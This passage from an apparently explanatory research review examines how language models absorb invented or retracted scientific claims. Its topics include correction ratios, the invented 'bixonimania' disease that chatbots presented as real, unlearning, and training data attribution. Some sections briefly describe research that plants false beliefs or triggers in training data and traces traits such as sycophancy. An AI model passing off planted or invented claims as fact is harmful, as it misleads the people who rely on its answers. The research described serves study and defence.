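| None (original model) | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
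| 10% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5 percent, while the largest share lowered the exam score by about three points. After training on health claims alone, the model rejected 84.2 percent of new health claims, 68.5 percent of science claims and 61.8 percent of politics claims.

These gains could partly reflect a general tendency to reject claims, which would be a poor way to handle open scientific questions. Raza and colleagues warn that models may start refusing legitimate questions, but they do not report how often their models rejected true claims. They also compare the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned only on the ordinary questions, so the corrections may not account for all of the gains.

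### The ratio and order of claims and corrections

The balance between true and false statements strongly affects direct answers. The capital experiments give two points of comparison, because the training text for the two smallest Qwen2.5 models always contained 465 true statements per country. The table shows them alongside the experiment by Churina and colleagues.

| Experiment | False share of statements about the fact | How often the false answer won |
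|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | 10% | 5–9% |
| Churina and colleagues | 50% | 27–33% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 500 false statements | 52% | 54.5% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, 1,000 false statements | 68% | 100% |
| Churina and colleagues | 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

In both experiments, false answers became more common as the share of false statements rose. The experiments used different facts, models and tests, so the rows for one cannot be compared directly with the rows for the other. Krestnikov found the same pattern in mathematics when the errors followed one consistent rule. A correction therefore has the best chance when true statements clearly outnumber false ones on the same question. One admission beneath one copy of the soda claim would be outnumbered if twenty other posts repeated the figure.

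Corrections may change a model's preference suddenly. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, models often kept the same preference over many checkpoints and then switched quickly to the false answer. If corrections work in the same way, a small number could appear to have no effect until a few more switch the model to the true answer. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The effect of order is harder to assess. In the capital experiments, the true statements came last, and the models' direct answers matched them. Slocum et al. and Churina et al. trained models on false text after pretraining had taught them the truth, and the models often adopted the false claims. Recent, concentrated text had a strong effect whether it was true or false. But each team changed the amount of text along with its position, so none of these results isolates the effect of order. A clean test would train two models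 on the same claims and corrections, in the same amounts, and reverse only the order.

Models retain some information about the order in which they learn things. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model in six stages and reported that its internal activations then reflected the order in which it had learned the facts. They also reported that this signal remained after further training on data from all the stages mixed together. In principle, a model could use this signal to favour newer information, but that would help only if corrections came after the claims they correct, and shuffled pretraining data does not ensure that order.

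### Which corrections are most likely to work

The evidence favours keeping a false claim out of the training text over trying to repair the model later. In the soda thread, the poster should therefore edit or delete the original post, because a reply or a label leaves the false sentence in the training text. An edited post can keep any useful explanation, but it has to correct both the number and the claimed effect on insulin.

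If a model has already learned the claim, the best-supported repair is to train it on many differently worded texts that state and apply the accurate position. For soda, these could include answers to questions about insulin, diet advice that doesn't assume an effect, and explanations of why the studies disagree. Developers should also keep accurate text on related subjects in the training data, and test the model with tasks such as meal planning as well as direct questions.

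This advice is less certain for open questions than for settled ones. Tian and Rizoiu replaced a false capital with a true one, but there is no accepted figure to replace "23 percent". A correction would have to teach the model that the question is unresolved, and none of these experiments tested whether learning this can displace a precise number.

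## Do deployed models repeat invented or retracted science?

Researchers who train their own models know which false claims the training text contains. Commercial chatbots are harder to study because their developers publish little about their training text, and many also search the web. The best-known test of these chatbots used a disease that a Swedish team invented in 2024.

### An invented disease

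Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how web text ends up in a chatbot's answers. Her team made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast episode, that she gave the papers about it an invented author at an invented university because she expected such sources to rank highly. She also mentioned the disease in blogs, which crawlers collect too.

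The team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted without peer review. Both preprints list a lead author whose name roughly means "lying loser". The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 and describes software that detects the disease with 92 percent accuracy. Its results section includes the statement "this entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*.

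Neither abstract says that the disease is invented. An expert might notice that both define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, or that the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But software that read only the abstracts would miss the admissions elsewhere in the papers, and in training those admissions would come too late to matter, like the one in the soda thread.

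| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | First blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT discuss bixonimania with users |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article citing the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

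Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises chatbot answers that Nature reported. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, the invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some questions named the disease, while others described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

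### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

The timing suggests that the April answers came from web searches. Developers usually stop collecting pretraining text months before they release a model, so these models had probably finished pretraining before the word "bixonimania" existed. Copilot was also part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The blog posts were probably the main source, because the first preprint appeared only in the last days of April and the second did not yet exist.

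A chatbot can also invent an answer about an unfamiliar word. Copilot's remark would fit almost any obscure disease, so it is weak evidence that Copilot had found the posts. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence if the question did not mention blue light, because nothing in the name suggests that cause. When users described only symptoms, the chatbot could not have taken the name from the question, and the team's posts were the only known source.

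Osmanovic Thunström designed the test this way because she reasoned that commercial models learn from Common Crawl, so whatever enters that archive will appear in their answers. However, filters remove most of the archive's pages, and researchers have needed far more than four documents to implant a belief, or even a trigger phrase, which, like the invented word, has no competing text.

Training is a more plausible explanation for later answers. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025, and by then newer models could have trained on the preprints and on pages that mentioned them. Those models could also have found the same pages by searching. A tester could separate the two explanations by turning off web search and putting the same questions to one model trained before March 2024 and another trained later.

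Whether chatbots mentioned bixonimania also depended on the conversation. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described red or pink eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They moved on to hyperpigmentation, and eventually bixonimania, only after she had ruled out the first two and mentioned long hours at a screen. Someone who asked a single question about sore eyes might therefore not have seen the term.

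The quoted answers show that several widely used chatbots presented an invented disease as real, but not how often this happened. Measuring that would require asking a fixed set of questions many times, counting every answer and doing the same for other invented diseases. A single disease, chosen partly because its name was unique, is also a poor guide to claims about subjects that many other pages discuss.

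### A journal article cites the preprint

In November 2024 the invented disease appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and found that those with more severe circles spent more time looking at screens. They also wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, citing only the second preprint.

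It is unclear whether they found the preprint themselves or an AI tool suggested it. The sentence in Cureus contains none of the preprint's jokes or admissions that could have warned readers. A chatbot that found the article would see an ordinary clinical study describing the disease as real.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made models treat bixonimania as more credible. This is plausible, since models generally favour reputable sources when documents in a prompt conflict. But testing it would require comparable answers from the same version of each chatbot before and after publication. Companies update their models and search systems often, so a later change in the answers could have other causes.

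Cureus retracted the article 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues less than two weeks later, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". After Nature's report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. Web search could explain this quick change, because a search for the name now finds news stories and an encyclopedia entry about the hoax. Developers could also have adjusted their products by hand.

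This correction had far more publicity than most. If the person who made up the soda figure admitted it in an old thread, a chatbot would find no news coverage of it. Newer models may also have trained on many articles that call bixonimania fake, so their answers no longer show how they would treat an invented disease that nobody has exposed.

### A meaningless phrase that models learned

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, is better evidence that a model can learn an error in training. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), writing in The Conversation, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. Digitisation software apparently joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase later appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning"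 look almost the same.

The three researchers gave language models passages from the original papers and checked how the models continued them. GPT-3 often produced the meaningless phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still reproduced the error. Text completions like these reflect what a model's weights contain more closely than answers from a chatbot with web search.

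The team concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source, but could not confirm this without access to the companies' training data, which methods for tracing an output to particular documents also need. The test began with text that led up to the error, so it shows that the models had stored the sequence of words. It does not show that they would recommend the technique to a scientist who asked which microscope to use.

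### Do models know which articles journals have retracted?

A retraction is a formal correction of a scientific article, but the notice often appears on a separate page, and old copies of the article may not mention it. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether three open models had learned about retractions in training. The models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B, ran without web access.

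Thelwall chose 161 retracted articles that had drawn unusual attention on social media, to give the models the best chance of having read about the retractions. Journals had retracted all the articles before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model saw an article's title and abstract and had to say whether the journal had retracted it and, if so, why.

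| Model | Retracted articles it identified, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models mostly recognised the same articles. All three identified 14 articles, but if they had guessed independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on fewer than one on average. Of the 161 articles, 36 were identified by at least one model and 125 by none. The overlap suggests that the models had learned something relevant from similar training text.

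Even when a model correctly reported a retraction, its detailed explanation was usually partly or completely wrong. Gemma, for example, correctly identified a superconductivity paper as retracted but cited data fabrication and problems with reproducibility. According to the journal's notice, however, the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

The models rarely mistook sound articles for retracted ones. Thelwall asked them the same question about 34,070 unretracted articles, and they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times when given the title and abstract and 55 times when given the full text. The full-text figure is about 0.1 percent of usable replies, but nearly half of the replies had no usable answer. Most of these articles were routine papers from eight journals by one publisher, while the retracted ones were famous, so a model that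 only associated notorious subjects with retraction could do well in this comparison. Famous, disputed articles that are still in good standing would make a harder test.

The prompt may also have led the models to look for a retraction notice in the abstract instead of using what they had learned in training. It told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often answered that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Asking what had happened to a named article might produce more correct answers.

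The models were also bad at identifying which articles deserved retraction. In a follow-up test, Thelwall asked them to look for clear methodological errors in the articles from the eight journals. Depending on the journal and model, they reported such errors in 58 to nearly 100 percent of the articles for which they gave a clear answer. A partial manual check found that some of these reports were wrong or described trivial errors.

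These results explain how a model without web access could cite a retracted finding without mentioning the retraction, although Thelwall did not test how often this happens. A chatbot that searches for the article can find the retraction notice if it checks for one.

### Can developers remove a scientific claim?

If a model has learned a claim that a journal later retracts, its developer could try to remove the claim without training a new model. Researchers call this unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on claims from computer science papers, medical papers and 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024.

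For each claim, the researchers generated several types of question, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers in one set and then tested it on both. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, it should also have failed the questions in the other set.

One method, gradient difference, reverses the usual training objective for the unwanted answers and keeps it for everything else. Training minimises:

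average log P(unwanted answer | question) + λ × average [−log P(correct answer to other questions | question)]

The first term falls as the unwanted answer becomes less probable, and the second falls as the model gets better at questions it should still answer. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. The other main method, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted answer as the rejected one in a preference comparison. The researchers combined it with the same protection for other knowledge.

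The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on the retracted papers. The "related claims", which the model should retain, come from papers that the retracted ones cite. MMLU is the general knowledge exam.

| Model and method | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Related claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
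| Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| Negative preference | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Negative preference | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference mostly taught Olmo to avoid answering certain questions. It halved Olmo's score on the questions used in unlearning but lowered its score on other questions by only 6 points. For computer science papers, the score fell from 94.2 to 58.2 percent on the questions used in unlearning and from 89.2 to 88.2 percent on the others.

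Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings and leave the claim in place. The last row of the table is an exception, because Llama also failed most of the other questions. But it lost 14 points on the general exam and 18 on related claims, so the method damaged knowledge the model should have kept. Llama's low scores also may not mean that the claim was gone, because a model without it could still get some multiple-choice questions right by chance. Llama may have learned to avoid the right answers.

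The researchers kept only questions that Olmo could already answer consistently, so the high scores before unlearning do not show how much retracted science models generally know. A model can also answer a true-or-false question because the claim sounds plausible. Both models are also small. A preliminary test with open-ended questions suggested that some of the forgetting extended beyond the original formats.

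### When a model's answer becomes a source

Chatbot answers and AI-written articles also end up on the web, where other models can find them. Suppose a health site publishes a model-written article saying that "some dieters report a 23 percent rise in insulin". A second model that searches for the figure finds it on both the forum and the health site, although both trace back to the same invented number.

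Counting such copies as independent evidence can make a weak claim look strong. If a reader starts with odds of 1 to 10 that a claim is true, and each independent report doubles those odds, five such reports raise them to 32 to 10, or a probability of 76 percent. If four of the five merely repeat the first, the odds should rise only to 2 to 10, or 17 percent.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated this process with four models and 12 factual claims, each with a true and a false version. In every round, two writers used the same model to write short articles from a packet of six items supporting the false version and two supporting the true one. From the third round on, some writers also received the articles from the previous round, while others received more outside material of similar length. The table counts the 96 articles that each group wrote in the fifth and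 last round.

| The article | With outside material only | With earlier articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contains it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorses it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopts the true version | 25 | 22 |

When earlier articles returned, the false claim appeared 7.3 percentage points more often, but fewer articles endorsed it. Writers tended to attribute it to other people. In one example, a NASA briefing took place in Washington, but the false version placed it in Houston. All eight final articles in the group with returned articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, though none endorsed it. In the other group, six of eight mentioned Houston without rejecting it. Such articles look cautious, but the next writer still receives the false detail.

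Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The other three models already included the claim in nearly every article, so their counts had little room to rise. Since three quarters of the relevant items in the packet were false, the experiment doesn't show how fast a rare claim would spread. The models' weights stayed the same, so Liu tested repeated reading rather than training. Published articles could still enter a later training corpus.

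Liu also tried to stop the repetition by replacing the false detail in some of the returned articles with a vague phrase, such as "one location" for Houston. This made almost no difference across the 12 claims. In one set of articles, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 of 48 cases before the edit and 36 of 48 after it, because the writers could still find the detail in the outside material. Correcting the health site's article would likewise do little to stop the soda figure from being repeated while the forum posts remained online.

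Liu suggests that search systems record which articles derive from which, so that several rewrites of one account do not count as separate evidence. Such a record would have linked the Cureus sentence about bixonimania to the preprint, so a chatbot could have treated the two as one source.

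## Can a model's belief be traced to the posts that taught it?

Suppose a language model without web access generates the claim that diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent. Forum posts that make this claim are an obvious possible source. To show that they caused the output, a researcher has to determine whether the model would have generated it without those posts in its training data. Training data attribution methods try to answer this question.

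The documents that contributed to a model's answer may not state the claim, and other documents may state it without having caused the answer. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the search for texts that shaped a model's behaviour contributive attribution, and the search for texts that support its output corroborative attribution. The soda example shows how the two searches can find different documents.

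| Text in the training data | Does it assert the soda figure? | Could it make "23 percent" a likelier answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post that gives the figure | Yes | Yes |
| Another such post, after the model has learned the figure well | Yes | Barely |
| A debunking post that quotes the figure | No | Yes, if the model learns the figure but not the denial |
| A page of percentages about other foods and hormones | No | Yes, by making a percentage a likely type of answer |

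### Search, retraining and gradients

The simplest approach is to search the training data for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this in real time for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. It finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the several trillion tokens of training text, and shows the documents that contain them. BM25, a standard search formula, can also find a post that phrases the claim differently, because it ranks documents by the individual words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

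If a search of the training data finds no document that mentions both "31 percent" and insulin, the model probably did not copy that figure from a post. But finding 200 posts with the figure "23 percent" does not show that any of them affected the model.

Retraining the model without the suspected posts is the most direct test, but pretraining a large model again for every suspicious answer would cost too much. The test would also need more than one retrained model, because two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models, so a small change in the answer could be due to chance.

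Gradient methods are meant to predict the result of retraining a model without retraining it. A text's gradient lists, for each of the model's weights, how much the loss on that text would change if the weight increased slightly. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should make the model more likely to produce the other.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics for this purpose. It predicts how the loss on a query would change if a training document had slightly more weight:

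change in query loss ≈ −ε × ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

- ∇L(query) is the gradient of the loss on the answer under investigation, here "23 percent" after the soda question.
- ∇L(document) is the gradient of the loss on the training document.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would quickly raise the loss on other documents and enlarges movements that would hardly affect them.
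- ε is the added weight. Each of n training documents normally has a weight of 1/n, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.
- The raised T means that the matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and the products added up.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first makes percentages more likely in answers to many questions, while raising the second makes "23 percent" more likely only in answers about soda. Other documents constrain the first weight tightly and the second loosely, so H has 10 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse has 0.1 and 2. The query gradient is (−1, −1), and the forum post's gradient is (−1, −2). If the training set contains 1,000 documents, the effect of removing the post works out as follows:

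1. Multiply the post's gradient by H⁻¹: (0.1 × −1, 2 × −2) = (−0.1, −4).
2. Combine the result with the query gradient: (−1 × −0.1) + (−1 × −4) = 4.1.
3. Multiply by −ε, which is 0.001 for a removal. The loss on "23 percent" rises by 0.0041.

If the model had given "23 percent" a probability of 35 percent, removing the post would lower it to about 34.9 percent.

A page of unrelated health statistics with a gradient of (−4, 0) has a result of only 0.4 in the second step, about a tenth of the post's. Without the Hessian, the post would score 3 and the statistics page 4, so the less influential document would rank first.

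### Why large models need approximations

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang found that the formula's predictions for a simple classifier of handwritten digits closely matched the results of retraining. Language models don't meet the assumption. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks until the loss stops falling, and that the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions.

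The size of the Hessian is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion weights, it has 64 quintillion entries. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, a method that compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and estimates the Hessian from the compressed gradients. Even with this compression, the index for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. Some other methods, such as EK-FAC, approximate the Hessian separately for each layer of the model, and others leave it out.

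Some methods follow the whole course of training instead of using only the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these methods usually assume a simpler rule for updating the weights than developers use. Using the right rule raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects in a fine-tuned Llama model from 0.33 to 0.67 in the best case and from 0.16 to 0.28 in the worst. In small image classifiers, the estimates were less accurate for examples from earlier in training, because errors build up over the remaining steps. If that also holds for language models, a forum post from early in pretraining would be especially hard to trace.

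Later training further complicates tracing. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC only to pretrained models, with 810 million parameters or more, so its results concern why a response was available before fine-tuning. For the soda figure, such an analysis might identify the posts that made "23 percent" a possible answer, but it would not explain why the finished assistant still gives that answer after instruction tuning.

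### Text search finds statements better than causes

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced another gradient method, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a fact. But it tests methods on a benchmark that scores them on whether they find texts that express the fact. A method can therefore score well without finding the cause, which helps explain why studies disagree about which methods work.

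Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues created that benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They fine-tuned mT5, a Google model, on sentences from Wikipedia and picked facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. For each fact, each method ranked several hundred candidate sentences. It got 1 if the highest-ranked sentence stating the fact came first, 1/2 if it came second, and 1/4 if it came fourth. The method's score, called the mean reciprocal rank, was the average over all facts.

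BM25 scored 0.78 without using any information about the model, while the best combination of gradients and internal activations scored 0.68. The true gap may be larger, because the short list of candidates made the task easier for every method except BM25.

When Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts and varied the wording, the order reversed, and the gradient method scored 1.00 to BM25's 0.88. They suggest two reasons. Real facts share names and phrases with the texts that state them, which helps a word search. The model had also seen Wikipedia in pretraining, so it may have partly known some of the real facts. Once a model predicts a fact confidently, its loss and gradient are close to zero, so a gradient method has little to detect, which the researchers call saturation.

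To trace facts to pretraining data, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and searched all of that text for the sources of 5,415 facts. They also tested whether the passages they found affected the model, by training the finished model for one step on a single passage and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer.

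| Method | Mean reciprocal rank for passages that state the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model's answer more. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

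However, the test measures the effect of training on a passage again, rather than the effect the passage had the first time. A post that taught the model the soda figure might have no further effect once the model has learned it. The test also suits gradient methods, which are designed to predict the effect of a small training step.

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported a guess. When asked where the runner Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. When the researchers traced 1,592 wrong answers, they found passages stating the model's answer in only 28.5 percent of cases. Many of those answers were correct in another sense, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that a false answer need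 not come from a false text.

### Tracing deliberately planted errors

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, made word overlap less useful for tracing a model's errors by planting the errors themselves. They chose 20 answers, such as "Italy", and consistently replaced each with a wrong one, such as "Canada", in half of the relevant training examples. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes made the same substitution on new questions. One model, whose training examples included one that placed the origin of an Italian cheese in Canada, wrote that Pietro Ferrero had died there. The task was to trace such errors to the altered examples.

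For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best gradient method placed 63 percent of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 31 percent for BM25. A method that compares the model's internal activations, which requires no gradients, also placed 63 percent there.

Retraining showed clearer differences between these methods. The team removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered answer, retrained the model, and repeated questions to which it had always given the planted answer. The retrained model still gave that answer 1.0 percent of the time when the best gradient method chose the removals, 20.2 percent when they were based on activations, and 27.3 percent when they were based on BM25. Another gradient method did worse than BM25, at 32.5 percent, so the result supports one way of comparing gradients, not all of them. The differences were smaller in a 1-billion-parameter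 model, where the rates ranged from 12.4 to 17.9 percent.

Some of the drop would probably have occurred after any retraining, because the team selected questions that the original model always got wrong. The published comparison does not include a test that removed random examples, which would show how much of the drop this explains. The comparison is therefore better evidence of which method works best than of how much the removed examples mattered.

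Retraining also showed on the older benchmark that the texts stating a fact most recognisably were not the ones that most affected the model's answers. BM25's top 50 results included 87 percent of the texts that stated a fact, compared with 26 percent for the best gradient method. But the largest model answered only 29.3 percent of questions correctly after ten texts chosen by a gradient method were removed, compared with 39.3 percent after removals based on BM25.

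### Many copies of one claim

Repetition makes it harder to trace an answer to any one post. Suppose 200 posts answer the soda question with "23 percent" and 100 other texts say "researchers disagree". A model that copies these frequencies gives "23 percent" a probability of 66.7 percent. Removing one post lowers it to 66.6 percent, so no single post appears to matter, even though removing all 200 lowers it to zero.

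Adding up the individual effects gives only a third of the true effect. Each removal on its own lowers the probability by about 0.11 points, which comes to 22 points for 200 removals. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) shows that the influence formula can also be inaccurate for groups, because it assumes a small change in the weights and removing a large group can change them a lot. The paper's correction accounts for interactions between documents and gave better estimates for linear models, which are far simpler than language models.

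In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues tested repetition directly in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented functions that each always return the same value, and varied how many differently worded documents described each function. For a function with 50 documents, an attribution method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top 50.

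| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | About 90% | Under 10% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 45% |

The researchers then added distractors, documents phrased like the test question but about other functions. TRAK's score fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's also dropped. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a name that no other document used. "Diet soda" and "insulin" are much more common, so BM25 would be worse at separating posts with the false figure from other posts on the subject.

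Yu and colleagues found that a few tokens in each document carried most of the evidence, and that averaging over the whole document hid it. In a long soda thread, the two tokens of "23 percent" might likewise be lost among thousands of others. The usual loss makes this worse. If p is the probability the model gives a token, the gradient of the usual loss is related to the gradient of another measure, the negative log-odds, as follows:

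gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p ÷ (1 − p)]

When the model predicts "23" with a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so the usual gradient is a hundredth of the other gradient. This is the saturation problem again, at the level of a single token. The posts that taught the model a figure become harder to identify as the probability it assigns to that figure rises.

Using log-odds as the loss and scoring only the ten most relevant tokens in each document added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found, depending on the method. Log-odds also helped on real facts from Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, accuracy dropped by 40 percent if TRAK had used log-odds and 8 percent if it had not. These improvements are large, but the tests used fine-tuning and single-token answers,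 whereas a belief about soda and insulin could appear in many different sentences.

### When a debunking post looks like a source

A post that says "there is no evidence that diet soda raises insulin by 23 percent" contains nearly all the words of the claim it rejects, so a word search would rank it close to a post that makes the claim. *DATE-LM* tested attribution methods on a similar problem, finding unsafe training examples among harmless ones. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals of harmful requests, the methods often mistook them for unsafe examples. In the largest model, the score of one leading gradient method fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of Wildguard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

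A high attribution score for the post debunking the soda figure might be correct, though. Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to stop models from learning plausible claims, so the post could have contributed to the answer its author was trying to prevent. Only retraining without the post would show whether it had strengthened or weakened the model's belief in the claim.

Tracing is also difficult because a belief is broader than one sentence. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that starting from a single answer favours training texts with similar wording. Their method instead looks for documents that strengthen a chosen pattern in the model's activations. They tested it on traits such as malice and sycophancy by removing high-scoring examples and retraining, and it worked at least as well as ordinary influence functions. A researcher could try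 the same with a pattern that distinguishes answers that assume soda affects insulin from answers that don't, but the published tests did not cover factual beliefs.

### Removing every text that states a fact

If repetition hides the effect of each document, one test is to remove every document that repeats the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues came close to this in an experiment published in November 2026. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and identified facts the models had learned, such as which city is a country's capital. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only the rarer part, and trained new models on what remained.

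On facts with enough support in the text, accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for models trained on a mixed corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for models trained on Wikipedia. More individual answers changed than these averages suggest. The Wikipedia figures imply that the original model got about 660 facts right. The new model got 261 of those wrong but got roughly 160 right that the original had missed. Some gains came from the multiple-choice format, since removing text about Warsaw can make a model less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Each condition had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the losses and gains.

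The researchers then tested influence methods on the facts the new models had lost, because the removed sentences had apparently taught those facts. At best, 35 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences from the mixed corpus mentioned both parts of the fact, compared with 26 percent from Wikipedia. With one method, 66 percent of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part, such as Paris without France. Very short sentences also ranked high, perhaps because the method adjusts for the size of each gradient and so gives a single name more weight.

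A model that often reads about Paris is more likely to name it as a capital, so even sentences that only mention the city may have helped teach it that fact. An invented percentage gets less of this indirect support, because nothing else in the corpus points to 23 percent rather than 31. But a model could infer from texts about sugar, sweeteners and diabetes that diet soda raises insulin, so it might hold this vaguer belief even if every forum post stating it were removed from the training data.

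### An experiment on disputed science

No published study appears to have traced a model's belief about disputed science to forum text. Researchers have tested the steps separately. Graf and colleagues followed comments into a training corpus, and Churina and colleagues measured how models' preferences between true and false answers shift as the share of false text grows. The missing experiment is to remove real forum posts about a disputed claim and retrain the model without them.

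Olmo 3 would be a good place to start because its training data are public, and its flashcards made from Reddit threads belong to a short stage after the main pretraining. A team could repeat that stage alone, at a small fraction of the cost of full pretraining:

1. Choose several dozen claims that the flashcards assert, including open disputes, settled questions that the public still disputes, and invented findings. Find every text in this stage that discusses them, and label whether it asserts, hedges or denies the claim.
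2. Record which texts BM25 and the gradient methods rank highest, before any retraining.
3. Starting from the same pretrained model, repeat the stage with the full data, without the flashcards that assert the claims, and without an equal number of other flashcards on the same subjects. Fill the gaps with unrelated text, and run each version several times.
4. Compare the models' free answers and their performance on related tasks, both before and after instruction tuning.

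The most important comparison is between the two reduced versions, one without the flashcards that assert the claims and one without other flashcards on the same subjects. If models trained on the first version stated the claims less often than models trained on the second, the assertions themselves would be responsible, not just the amount of text about the subject. Removing a quarter, half and then all of the assertions would show how far the remaining copies make up for the missing ones. Further versions could leave out the texts that each attribution method ranked highest. Others could leave out the texts that deny a claim, to test whether debunking posts help or harm.

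For open disputes, the researchers would also need to grade how well each model describes the disagreement. If a model still made a claim after every removal, it might have learned the claim from forum posts in the main pretraining data. To test that, the researchers would need to pretrain smaller models from scratch, with and without those posts.

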